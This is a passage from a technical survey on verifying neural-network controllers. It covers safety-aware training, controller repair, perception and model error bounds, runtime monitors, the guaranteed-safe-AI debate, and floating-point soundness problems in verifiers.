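The loss of performance may matter more. In a task where a drone moves only up and down, the most robust controller flew more slowly and reached its goal later. Wendl and colleagues say that such controllers can do worse than ordinary ones when sensor errors are small or absent. The networks were also small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Training on sets guarantees nothing until a verifier has checked the trained controller. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Wendl and colleagues could only test the controller against attacks, because no verifier supports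 such complex dynamics.

### Putting the reachable set into the loss

Training can also penalise the reachable set of the whole loop. Suppose the controller is kN(x), where training can change k. For k ≥ 2, the same linear bounds as before put the state within 0.75k - 1 of zero after one step. When k = 3, this bound is 1.25, so the computed set extends outside the starting interval. If the penalty is the amount by which the bound exceeds 1, gradient descent lowers k until it reaches 8/3. The computed set then fits inside the starting interval, which proves safety for all time by induction.

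In this case, the last training step contains the proof if the bounds are sound. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* uses the same idea to train and verify a certificate at the same time. This approach requires a verifier that can compute how its bounds change with the weights, which immrax can do for the entire closed loop.

The example also shows how performance can suffer. The controller with k = 3 was already safe, and training changed it only because the bounds were too loose to prove it safe. With tighter bounds, training would change the controller less, but tighter bounds take longer to compute, and training computes bounds thousands of times.

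### Provably correct training

Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, do the safety analysis before training. In each of its linear pieces, a ReLU network outputs Kx + b for some slope K and offset b. (With several state variables, K is a matrix.) Their method works out which values of K and b are safe in each part of the state space:

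- Divide the states into cells, and the possible values of K and b into boxes.
- For every cell and every box, compute a set that contains all possible next states.
- Mark the obstacles as unsafe. Then mark every cell from which each box might lead to an unsafe cell, and repeat until there are no new ones.
- In each remaining cell, allow only the boxes that are certain to lead to other remaining cells.

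In the one-variable example with b = 0, the next state is (1 + 0.5K)x. Any K from -4 to 0 is safe because it keeps the next state between -1 and 1. If ordinary training produces a piece with slope 0.3, a step called projection changes the weights so that the slope is 0 or less. Projection changes only the last layer, so the borders between the linear pieces stay where they were, and a linear program can find a small enough change.

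The resulting controller avoids the obstacles for all time, at least at the discrete time steps. Sun and Shoukry cannot guarantee in the same way that it reaches its goal, so that needs a separate check. Each cell has its own small network, so if the check fails, only the networks for the cells responsible need more training.

The method was tested on a wheeled robot with three state variables, using 552 cells, 160 boxes and four hidden neurons per cell. The safety analysis took a little over two minutes, and collecting examples and training took about 14 more. Three ordinary networks trained on the same examples for comparison, the largest with three layers of 128 neurons, each led to a collision from some starting states. A controller trained with the method also drove a small robotic car safely through several laps of a track.

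The number of cells is the main limitation. On a simple linear model, the analysis took about a second with two state variables and 2.8 hours with ten. Even these times are for a coarse grid, in which each additional variable only doubled the number of cells. In Sun and Shoukry's table, doubling the number of cells makes the slowest part of the analysis take about four times as long, although they describe the running time as linear in the number of cells.

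### Networks built for verification

A two-level lattice network, which Shoukry and colleagues proposed for controllers in 2020, computes the maximum of several minimums of linear functions. For example,

max(-0.5, min(0.5, -x))

outputs -x but limits the command to between -0.5 and 0.5. The output is at least c exactly when all the linear functions in some group are at least c. One linear program per group therefore settles whether the output can ever reach c, so a network with 50 groups needs 50 linear programs.

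It is harder to check whether the output can fall to c, because every group must then contain a function that is at most c. But with few inputs, the number of cases is manageable. For two inputs, the points where a linear function equals c form a line, and 20 lines divide the plane into at most 211 regions. Each function stays on one side of c throughout a region, so a verifier can check the regions one by one. With five inputs there are up to 21,700 regions, compared with about a million combinations of 20 yes-or-no choices.

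The drawback of lattice networks is their size. A deep ReLU network can have far more linear pieces than neurons, and a lattice network needs a separate linear function for each distinct piece.

Shoukry's group has also worked on activations that are Bernstein polynomials. With an input t between 0 and 1, a Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 has the form

c₀(1 - t)² + 2c₁t(1 - t) + c₂t²

Training chooses the coefficients c₀, c₁ and c₂. The factors (1 - t)², 2t(1 - t) and t² are never negative and add up to 1, so the output lies between the smallest and the largest coefficient. A verifier can therefore read off bounds with almost no computation. With coefficients 0, 1 and 0, the bounds are 0 and 1, although the true maximum is 0.5. Cutting the interval in half gives coefficients of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 on the left half and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the right, which makes the bounds exact.

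Both designs reduce the computation needed to answer open-loop questions, but they do not change the plant, so they may help little in a closed-loop proof where most of the error comes from the plant.

### Repair after a failed proof

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers that are easier to verify and to change later. They round each input to a grid and compute the command with a circuit of small lookup tables, which gradient descent can still train. All states in a grid cell get the same command, so a verifier can run the circuit once per cell instead of bounding a network's outputs. An engineer can also change the command in one cell without affecting the others.

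The repair method ReachECO begins with a normal forward analysis. If a computed box would enter the unsafe set, ReachECO searches for a different command that prevents this. Sometimes no command does, for example when a car is already going too fast to stop before an obstacle. ReachECO then goes back one step and searches for a command that lets the system stay safe for one step longer. Different failures may require different changes to the same cell's command, so a constraint solver chooses one command per cell that resolves them all, preferably one close to the original. The forward analysis then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

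Kresse and colleagues prove that this process always ends, and that any controller it returns is safe for the stated time. If the search tries every available command, it also finds a repair whenever one exists that the computed sets are tight enough to confirm. With many possible commands, such a full search is impractical. These are their results:

| Task | Controllers | Time for repair and proof | Cells changed |
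|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 | 19 seconds on average | about 13% |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | 5, none and 3,309 |
| Car among obstacles | 1 | 42 seconds | 39 |

The docking result is the most surprising, because no tool in the closed-loop competition could prove that benchmark. Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting set and followed the spacecraft for more than 850 steps, until it had docked. One of their controllers needed no repair, so the controllers' structure probably explains much of the success. The controllers also performed about as well as the competition's network, with average rewards between 2.99 and 3.07, compared with 3.10 for the network.

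The car never crashed in 1,000 simulated runs before its repair, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. The simulations rarely visited some of the cells that ReachECO changed. These cells may contain rare faults or just false alarms, and the proof doesn't show which.

For cruise control, Kresse and colleagues also tried retraining ordinary ReLU networks on the unsafe regions that Teuber and colleagues' verifier found. Retraining led to proofs after about 29 minutes on average but changed the networks' behaviour in almost half of the cases. Adding a small patch to a ReLU network changed its behaviour in only 1.2% of cases, but the verifier could not read the patched network and so could not prove it safe. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the controllers differed in type and in how safe they were to begin with.

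ReachECO has so far worked only on systems with few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues had to write the reachability calculations separately for each task.

### Why not use a conventional controller?

Anyone who needs a proof could also use a conventional controller instead of a neural network. Several networks in the competition learned to imitate conventional controllers. The attitude control network, for example, learned from a known nonlinear control law, which an engineer could use directly.

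One reason to prefer a network is speed. The unicycle's network imitates model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem for every command. This can be too slow for a small on-board computer. Sun and Shoukry also used such a solver as a teacher, and they describe the trained network as almost instantaneous. But they don't report how long the solver takes for one command, so their experiments don't show that the robot needed a network. The need is clearer for ACAS Xu, where the networks replace a lookup table that uses a lot of memory.

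For some tasks, nobody knows how to write a good conventional controller. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) mentions household assistants and other robots that work alongside people in unstructured surroundings. These systems are also hard to verify, because nobody has precise equations for the surroundings and the networks are far larger than any controller in the competition. For now, closed-loop proofs are mostly available for systems simple enough that a conventional controller might also work.

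## Does the proof hold in the real world?

Every proof described so far is about a set of equations. If the real machine behaves differently, it can crash even though the proof contains no mistake. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, discuss this problem with the example of a car approaching a stop sign. Let d be the distance to the sign, v the speed, b the strongest braking, A the strongest acceleration and ε the longest time between commands. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

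2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

This leaves enough room to stop after one full interval of acceleration. With v = 20, b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, in metres and seconds, the sign must be at least 42.8 metres away. KeYmaera X can prove that a car obeying this rule never passes the sign.

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car by only 4 metres per second squared. A car that starts braking 40 metres from the sign needs 50 metres to stop, so it stops 10 metres past the sign. The theorem is still true, but it assumes stronger braking than this car can achieve on a wet road.

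Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions behind such proofs that real autonomous systems break:

- The system knows where all the relevant objects are, at least to within a known error.
- The designer knows every action that the system, and every other agent nearby, might take in each state.
- The equations of motion are accurate enough to predict how those actions affect safety.

The wet road violates the last of these. The first fails if the car's camera misjudges the distance, because the proof assumes that d is the true distance. If the sign is 35 metres away and the camera measures 40, the car stops 5 metres too late. A model doesn't have to predict what other agents will do, but it has to include everything they might do. Teuber and colleagues' collision-avoidance proofs, for example, did not carry over to an intruder that could climb or descend.

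### Why "recognises the runway" is not a specification

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains that a verifier needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to check. The property is hard to state for a system that has to find a runway by camera, because nobody has a formula that determines whether an image shows a runway, as |x| ≤ 2 determines whether a state is safe.

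There are about 10^578,000 possible greyscale images of 400 by 600 pixels with 256 shades. People can label some of these images, but the labels don't determine the right answer for the rest. A program that labelled every image correctly would already be a perfect runway detector, so the network would be unnecessary. Some images, such as those taken in thick fog, may not have a right answer.

The image questions in the open-loop competition avoid this problem because each starts from a picture with a known label. Fulton and colleagues point out that other properties matter too, such as that the system should not lose track of an object when something passes in front of it. That property concerns a sequence of images. Verifiers for image networks can handle many inputs but not sequences of this kind. Tools for physical systems can handle behaviour over time, but only with few variables.

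A closed-loop specification doesn't have to mention pixels, because the requirement that the aircraft stay on the runway is about its position. But the proof lacks the link between position and image. If p(x) is the image that the camera produces in state x, the network's command is N(p(x)), and an ordinary closed-loop analysis could proceed if p were available.

### Modelling the sensor

For simple sensors, p follows from geometry. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) studies a robot that navigates by lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of many laser beams. Suppose the robot is at (x, y) and a beam pointing in the direction of increasing x hits a wall along the line x + y = 10. The measured distance is then 10 - x - y, which is linear in the position. This formula holds until the robot moves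 far enough that the beam hits a different wall.

Sun and colleagues therefore cut the floor into regions in which each beam always hits the same wall. With 12 obstacle corners and 298 beams, this produced 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. Inside a region, the lidar and the ReLU network together are piecewise linear, so a solver can check which regions the robot might enter next. The method then works back from the obstacles to find every region that might lead to a collision. Sun and Shoukry's later training method does the same with its cells. A robot that starts in any other region never collides, however long it runs.

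The running time depends heavily on the network. One preparatory step finds which on/off patterns of the ReLUs can occur in a region. For a network with 32 neurons in one hidden layer, only 11 of the 4.3 billion patterns could occur, and finding them took 3 seconds. For 62 neurons in three layers, the same step took three and a half hours. Even at 3 seconds each, 142,487 regions would take about five days. The method assumes linear motion, a fixed heading, obstacles known in advance and perfect lidar readings.

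A camera is harder to model because perspective involves dividing by distance, which a ReLU network can't do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, deal with this for an aircraft approaching a runway. They describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the picture, instead of by its position and pitch. Their camera has 16 by 16 pixels, and a pixel is 1 if an edge of the runway crosses it and 0 if not. In the new coordinates, this test depends only on whether certain linear expressions have the same sign. Two nonzero numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when

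|a + b| = |a| + |b|

and |a| is ReLU(a) + ReLU(-a). The whole camera therefore becomes a ReLU network whose weights come from geometry and not from training. Its output feeds into the controller, and an open-loop verifier can treat the two as one network that takes in the aircraft's state.

For each edge of the runway, the camera network needs 68 neurons per pixel, or about 17,400 in total, while the controller has only 256. At 400 by 600 pixels, the camera network would need 16 million per edge. The argument also has a gap. Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that the network and the camera agree everywhere, but they can't, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously and a pixel jumps from 0 to 1. Strictly, the proof applies only to the network that stands in for the camera.

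Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the states into 4,096 cubes. They worked out how much the command could vary within each cube before the aircraft might enter an unsafe region, then used PeregriNN to check that the network stayed within that limit. This took 76 seconds per cube on average, so checking all of them would take three and a half days. They report that the network is safe, but the result is narrow. The specification rules out one unsafe region in the air, at an altitude of 200 metres, and the analysis covers 20 steps of a tenth of a second. The result doesn't show that the aircraft lands on the runway, and the model doesn't include wind or image noise.

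### Assuming a bound on the error

The alternative is to leave the images out. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write the output of a perception network as

y = g(x) + v

where g(x) is the quantity the network should report, such as the car's position, and v is its error. If v has a known bound, it is just another disturbance, and existing tools can handle it.

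In the one-variable example, suppose the controller receives x + v instead of x, where v is the perception error. The next state is then 0.5x - 0.5v. If |x| and |v| are both at most 2, the next state is also at most 2 in size, so the system is safe for all time with any perception error up to 2. The proof takes one line because it assumes that the error never exceeds 2, which is the hard part to show. Daggitt and colleagues make the same kind of assumption about their car, that its sensor error is at most 0.25.

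An engineer can pick a bound that looks generous. Geng and colleagues mention earlier work that used a hand-chosen bound to search for failures of vision-based controllers, and they object that such a bound can't support a formal guarantee. A very large bound is more likely to be true but may make the proof fail.

### Estimating the bound from data

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to compute a bound that holds for the next error with a stated probability. Suppose an engineer records 19 runs of a system and notes the largest perception error in each. If the next run happens under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it exceeds all the others is therefore at most 1 in 20, so the largest of the 19 recorded errors bounds it with at least 95% probability. This works for any distribution of errors, provided the runs are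 exchangeable, which means that their order does not affect their joint probability.

With N recorded runs and an allowed failure probability α, the bound is the kth smallest recorded error, where k is (N + 1)(1 - α) rounded up. For 1,500 runs and α = 0.05, the bound is the 1,426th smallest error.

Errors within a run are not exchangeable, because a camera that is wrong now will probably still be wrong a moment later. One remedy is to compute a separate bound for each time step and divide α among the steps. With α = 0.05 and 90 steps, each bound may fail with probability at most 0.05/90, so a finite bound requires at least 1,799 runs. The bounds also tend to be very loose.

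Geng and colleagues divide the states instead of the time steps, because perception errors often depend on where the system is. A camera image may blur at high speed, for instance. Their method works as follows:

- Cut the state space into regions, and divide α among them.
- For each region, take the largest error of each recorded run while it was in that region, and compute the conformal bound from these values.
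- Run an ordinary reachability tool, here Verisig, with the bound for whichever region the system might be in.

The probabilities of failure add up to at most α, so with probability at least 1 - α, all the bounds hold throughout the run and the computed sets therefore contain its every state. A search algorithm chooses the cuts using separate data and gives extra weight to early steps because early errors have more time to grow.

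They tested this on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task that Ivanov and colleagues had used for Verisig. A convolutional network estimated the car's position from 400-by-600-pixel images that they had blurred, and a small network chose the commands. They used 500 of the 4,000 simulated runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. The target was 95%. The total width in the table is the sum of the widths of the computed sets over all 90 steps, so smaller is better.

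| Error bounds | Total width | Hours | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 116 | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 107 | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 256 | 95.2% |
| Separate bound for each time step, optimised | 5.51 | 48 | 94.2% |

The last row shows the best of four versions of a rival method that weights the time steps by recorded errors. Using seven regions gave sets about 20% narrower but took five times as long, because a set that crosses the border between two regions has to continue as two branches. With two regions, the method did much worse than the rival method.

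An earlier version, in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), gave every region the same share of α. The new version can vary the shares, but this hardly changed the widths. With seven regions, the total width was 4.36 either way.

### What the 95% covers

The reachability analysis in this method is as strict as any other. Its result is a probability because one of its inputs is estimated from a sample, and errors outside the sample may be larger than any in it.

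The guarantee is for a run from a random starting state, whereas the usual proof covers every allowed start. A car could fail every time from one starting position and still meet the 95% target if it rarely starts there. But a run that breaks the error bounds can still avoid a crash, so the real failure rate may be far below 5%.

For safety-critical systems, 95% is low. The same method can give a higher probability, but a finite bound with a failure probability of one in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded runs. These runs must also come from the system as it will operate, with the same controller. If engineers retrain the controller, they have to record new data, because the car may visit other places and see other images.

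Changes in the surroundings are harder to handle because they may go unnoticed. Manganaris and colleagues describe poor performance outside the training conditions as a well-known weakness of learned controllers. Geng and colleagues imitated such a change by blurring the images given to a perception network trained on sharp ones. But they computed the bounds from runs with the same blur as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that the method can measure a network's errors in unfamiliar conditions, but not that bounds computed in clear weather hold in fog, and there is no reason to expect them to.

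### When the plant model is wrong

Errors in the equations of motion can be handled in similar ways. An engineer who knows roughly how wrong the equations are can add a disturbance term to cover the difference. The stop-sign proof works for a wet road if b is lowered from 5 to 4. The car must then stop accelerating 53 metres before the sign instead of 42.8, even on dry roads.

A disturbance term is less useful if the model leaves out something structural, such as a delay. In the one-variable example, the steeper controller -3x turns x into -0.5x at each step, so it looks very safe. Suppose that in the real system each command arrives one step late. If the state has been resting at 1, its next values are -0.5, -2, -1.25, 1.75 and 3.6, the last of which is beyond the limit of 2. The proof would correctly have failed with a disturbance range wide enough to include the effect of the delay, but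 an engineer who doesn't know about the delay has no reason to choose such a wide range.

Engineers can also fit the model to recorded data. Some methods that Geng and colleagues cite use no equations and estimate the reachable sets directly from recorded runs. This helps with systems too complicated to describe by hand, but the result is again statistical and holds only for conditions like those in the recordings. Geng and colleagues keep the equations where they are known because this gives tighter sets.

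Fulton and colleagues argue that showing a car is safe through driving data alone, without equations, would take an unrealistic amount of driving, and that even a slight modification would mean starting again. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and a fatal crash of an Uber car in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a modified system is as safe as the original. A proof can be easier to update. If it relies on a contract on the network's commands, for example, only the network has to be checked again after retraining.

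### Monitors and fallback controllers

Fulton and colleagues recommend that the system keep checking its modelling assumptions while it runs. In the stop-sign example, a car that brakes fully from 20 metres per second should slow to 19.5 in a tenth of a second. If it slows only to 19.6, it is decelerating at 4 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 5, and the monitor detects that the braking assumption is false.

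The car then needs a safe fallback. A common design, called Simplex, pairs a high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor watches the system and switches control to the simple controller when a violation seems likely. The high-performance controller can be a neural network of any complexity, because the proof covers only the monitor, the simple controller and the physics.

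The handover, however, has to happen while the fallback controller is still safe. If the weak brakes are detected only 38 metres from the sign, the car needs 48 metres to stop, and no fallback controller can help. The fallback's own proof must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. Here that means planning for weak brakes from the start and allowing the extra 10 metres to stop. The monitor also has to detect the stop sign, and if it uses the same camera and perception network as the main controller, it will miss any sign that the controller misses.

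Fulton and colleagues tried a related idea in a video game, Road Runner, in which a bird has to avoid a car and a coyote. Their system, FOSSIL, located these objects by comparing the screen image with stored templates. A monitor derived from a formula then blocked any action that could lead to a collision, and the network learned to play within those limits. Penalising the network for attempting blocked actions lowered its score and didn't teach it to stay away from unsafe states. A second version learned the effects of its own actions during play and arrived at much better limits than the hand-written ones. Fulton and colleagues call these experiments exploratory, and a game with a handful of known images is much simpler than a real street.

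### Controllers built on foundation models

Some robots now use foundation models, such as language models or models that turn images and instructions into actions. These are very large networks trained on broad data. They are far too large for the closed-loop tools. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose leaving these models unverified and not letting them control the machine directly.

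In the proposed design, the foundation model translates sensor data into an explicit list of objects, positions and relations that is small enough for formal analysis. Planning and control use this list. A contract between the model and these components would fix the vocabulary, the units and how long each entry is valid, and state how uncertain the entry is and under which conditions the model is reliable. The model would have to report "unknown" when those conditions fail, so that later components don't treat a guess as a fact. Conformal error bounds are one way to quantify the uncertainty. A Simplex monitor and a verified fallback controller guard the system while it runs.

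This is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors will carry over into the list. If the foundation model overlooks a pedestrian, every later proof is about a street without that pedestrian. The design makes explicit the assumption that the list is accurate, so engineers can test and monitor it, but it can't guarantee that the assumption is true.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

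*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes this style of argument for AI systems in general. Such an argument needs a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing, the main method today, is not enough for safety-critical uses.

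They grade world models on a scale. At level 0 there is no model, and at level 1 the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 5 no model is necessary, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. An open-loop property such as "never command a turn of more than 3 degrees per second" belongs at level 5, but few useful properties are so independent of the system's surroundings.

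The main objection is that no world model can be accurate enough. Andrew Dickson and others have raised it against this programme, but the objection is older. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier author who calls it "intractable" to link an agent's actions to real outcomes, because no complete physical model of the world exists. It also quotes Klein's remark that nobody can verify a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, since nobody knows what it will do.

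Contracts partly address Klein's objection, because nobody has to predict which permitted command the network will output, and a monitor can block all other commands. The proof still depends on how the car responds to them.

A model can be crude and still support a proof, as long as it includes everything the real system can do, so the demand for a complete model is also too strong. The assumption "the brakes achieve at least 4" leaves out the chemistry of rubber, but it is true on many roads and is enough to prove that the car stops. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise think that engineers may be able to write adequate models by hand in some cases, and they want the relevant parts of a model to be open to inspection or monitoring at run time. The guarantee they propose may also be probabilistic.

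The objection is strongest where the surroundings contain people. A model that lets pedestrians do anything physically possible is surely accurate, but in a crowded street we could probably use it to prove only that the car must not move. A model of what pedestrians usually do would allow the car to drive, but someone will eventually do something the model excludes. The answer to the dispute therefore depends on whether a particular task has a model that allows for everything that might happen and still rules out enough to prove something useful. For cars and aircraft in simple traffic, some models come close. Nobody has shown such a model for a household robot, let alone for the effects of a general AI system on society.

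The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially led. The programme's original aim in 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields, as Nora Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis. One part of the programme was to develop machine learning for this purpose. The second phase of that part would have run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*.

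ARIA stopped that phase before choosing a team, and its *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists it as cancelled. ARIA (2025) explains that frontier models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team. Ammann has become programme director and Dalrymple a technical adviser. The programme page describes a sharper focus on general tools for mathematical assurance and on cybersecurity, and an earlier ARIA update also named microelectronics as a likely early application.

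ARIA's stated reason for the change is unrelated to the accuracy of world models, so the change doesn't show that the critics were right. But it does move the work to an area where their objection is weaker, because a program's code defines what it does far more exactly than any equation describes a wet road. Even there, a proof may not account for faulty hardware or a careless user.

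## Can the verdict be trusted enough for certification?

Even when the equations describe the machine well, the verdict can be wrong, because verifiers are large programs and have bugs. Nearly all of them also calculate with rounded numbers, although the theorems they rely on assume exact ones.

### How rounding can produce a false proof

A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are up to 8 apart, so a computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Consider this controller for the one-variable example:

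M(x) = C - ReLU(x + C), with C = 100,000,000

In exact arithmetic, M outputs -x for every x between -1 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, x + C rounds to C, so the output is always 0. Suppose we want to verify that the command stays between -0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that uses 32-bit numbers computes 0 at both ends of the range and returns "verified", although the exact network outputs -1 at x = 1. The program is unsound even though the method it implements is sound. Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, but they add up many more numbers, and the rounding errors can change a verdict that depends on a very small margin.

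Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the whole problem, because the deployed network doesn't run in exact arithmetic. An exact verifier would prove that M halves the state at every step, but if the real machine runs M in 32-bit arithmetic, the command is 0 and the state never moves. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls the deployed network a fundamentally different mathematical object from the theoretical one that verifiers analyse. It attributes the difference mainly to the order of the additions rather than to rounding as such. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + C) - C is 0, while 1 + (C - C) is 1. The order can depend on the processor and the software, so the same weights can give different outputs on different machines. An attacker could design a network that misbehaves only on certain hardware, and a proof about the theoretical network would not reveal it.

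### Wrong verdicts on record

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's verdict in practice. They searched efficiently for inputs that proved a complete verifier wrong about a pretrained network it had declared robust for certain inputs. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results.

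The open-loop competition, VNN-COMP, has the best public record of wrong verdicts. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right. SobolBox comes close to guessing. It searches for a violation by sampling and optimisation, and if the outputs it finds stay clear of the forbidden range, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

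These are the wrong results that Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. counted in the regular track. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance of one in a million | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
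| SuperSimple | - | - | 14 |
| ACT | - | - | 10 |
| Agate | - | - | 955 |

The counts include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The middle column also makes some tools look worse than they were. With the tolerance, a counterexample could count even if it missed the forbidden range by a millionth, and any proof of the same property was then marked wrong. Such a near miss doesn't violate the original property, so PyRAT's two "wrong" proofs may both be correct. The organisers dropped this rule in 2026 because it changed the property being checked.

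NeuralSAT's count rose from 5 to 94, although its listed code version was the same. New benchmarks and stricter rules for counterexamples presumably explain most of the increase. NeuralSAT lost 14,100 points before scaling because of those 94 results, which probably contributed to its fall in the ranking. A tool's good record on one set of benchmarks is therefore limited evidence of how it will perform on the next.

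The counts can also miss errors. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns 10 points, like a correct one. Two benchmarks are designed to expose false proofs. SoundnessBench contains questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual gradient search rarely finds. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas into networks, half with a solution and half without, so the right answers are known in advance. The organisers say they will explore using known answers for scoring, but so far they have relied on disagreements between tools.

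Errors can come from reading the input as well as from arithmetic. The competition's old file format had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read the problems. These programs differed subtly, so two tools could in principle check slightly different problems. The 2026 format has a formal grammar and comes with standard programs for reading it. A "proved" verdict also need not come from a proof. One of NNV's methods uses conformal prediction and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so an engineer has to find out which method produced the verdict.

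### Rounding outwards

The standard protection against a verifier's own rounding errors is interval arithmetic with outward rounding. After each operation, the program rounds the lower end of the interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result.

For the controller M, x + C lies between 99,999,999 and 100,000,001. The nearest 32-bit numbers outside this range are 99,999,992 and 100,000,008. The verifier therefore computes an output range of -8 to 8 and returns "unknown" instead of a false proof. With 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits, the same calculation gives exactly -1 to 1.

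PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness. In 2026 they limited the claim to CPUs, but their entry that year ran on a machine with a GPU, so the claim may not cover all of its results. The description of α,β-CROWN mentions 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but contains no such claim.

Outward rounding also covers the deployed network if the machine does the same operations in the same order, because each rounded result then lies inside the computed interval. If the order differs, a result can fall outside the interval. For example, suppose C is so large that 1 + C rounds to C. The interval for 1 + (C - C) contains only 1, but a machine that calculates (1 + C) - C gets 0. Either the proof has to cover every order the hardware might use, or the hardware and software have to keep to the order the proof assumes.

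Input quantization, which Bak and Tran used for ACAS Xu, can avoid this problem for networks with few inputs, because engineers can run the deployed code on the deployed processor for every possible rounded input. If the code always gives the same output for the same input, these runs provide the network's exact outputs, so the analysis doesn't need to approximate them.

Developers can also look for bugs in a verifier by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every value lies within the bounds the verifier computed, as ACT does. Any value outside them reveals an error, but passing the test doesn't prove the bounds are right.

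### Replaying a counterexample

A "violated" verdict is easier to check than a "verified" one, because anyone can run the network on the reported input. But that check can be inconclusive. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found for the first time that running the same counterexample on different hardware could give different outputs, only some of which violated the property.

The organisers now replay every counterexample with fixed versions of the software, on an ordinary processor. This makes the result reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity" for borderline cases. An engineer concerned with a particular machine should replay the counterexample on it. A violation by a wide margin is likely to survive small differences in rounding. In a closed loop, the plant's motion needs checking too, so CORA and JuliaReach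 recompute a suspicious run with guaranteed bounds.

### Proofs that another program can check

No single run of the network can confirm that a property holds for all inputs, but the verifier can write down its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this ability to Marabou, a verifier that searches by splitting ReLUs into on and off cases and solving linear constraints.

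The small question from the chapter on open-loop procedures shows how it works. It asked whether s = N(x) + x can be -0.2 or less. If A is the output of the left ReLU and B that of the right one, the network gives

A - B + x - s = 0

Suppose the right ReLU is on, so B - x = 0. Adding the two equations gives A - s = 0. But a ReLU's output is never negative, so A is at least 0. Since s is at most -0.2, A - s must be at least 0.2, which is a contradiction. The proof for this case is just the list of multipliers (1, 1), which means that each equation is multiplied by 1 before they are added.

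If the right ReLU is off, B = 0. The left ReLU's output, A, is never less than its input, -x, so A + x - t = 0 for some t that is at least 0. Subtracting this from the first equation, which corresponds to multipliers (1, -1), gives t - B - s = 0, and the left side is again at least 0.2.

Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that if a set of linear equations has no solution within given bounds on the variables, some list of multipliers combines the equations into one that is plainly impossible within those bounds. Finding the multipliers may take a long time, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition.

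The complete proof is a tree, with a branch for each split and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker has to confirm that:

- the constraints at the root match the original question;
- each split covers both the on and the off case of a ReLU;
- any bounds deduced from a ReLU follow rules agreed in advance;
- the multipliers at the end of each branch lead to a contradiction.

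Marabou also tightens the bounds on its variables thousands of times during a search, and storing a proof of each step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of multipliers for each variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound. They update a list whenever its bound improves.

### What the proofs cost

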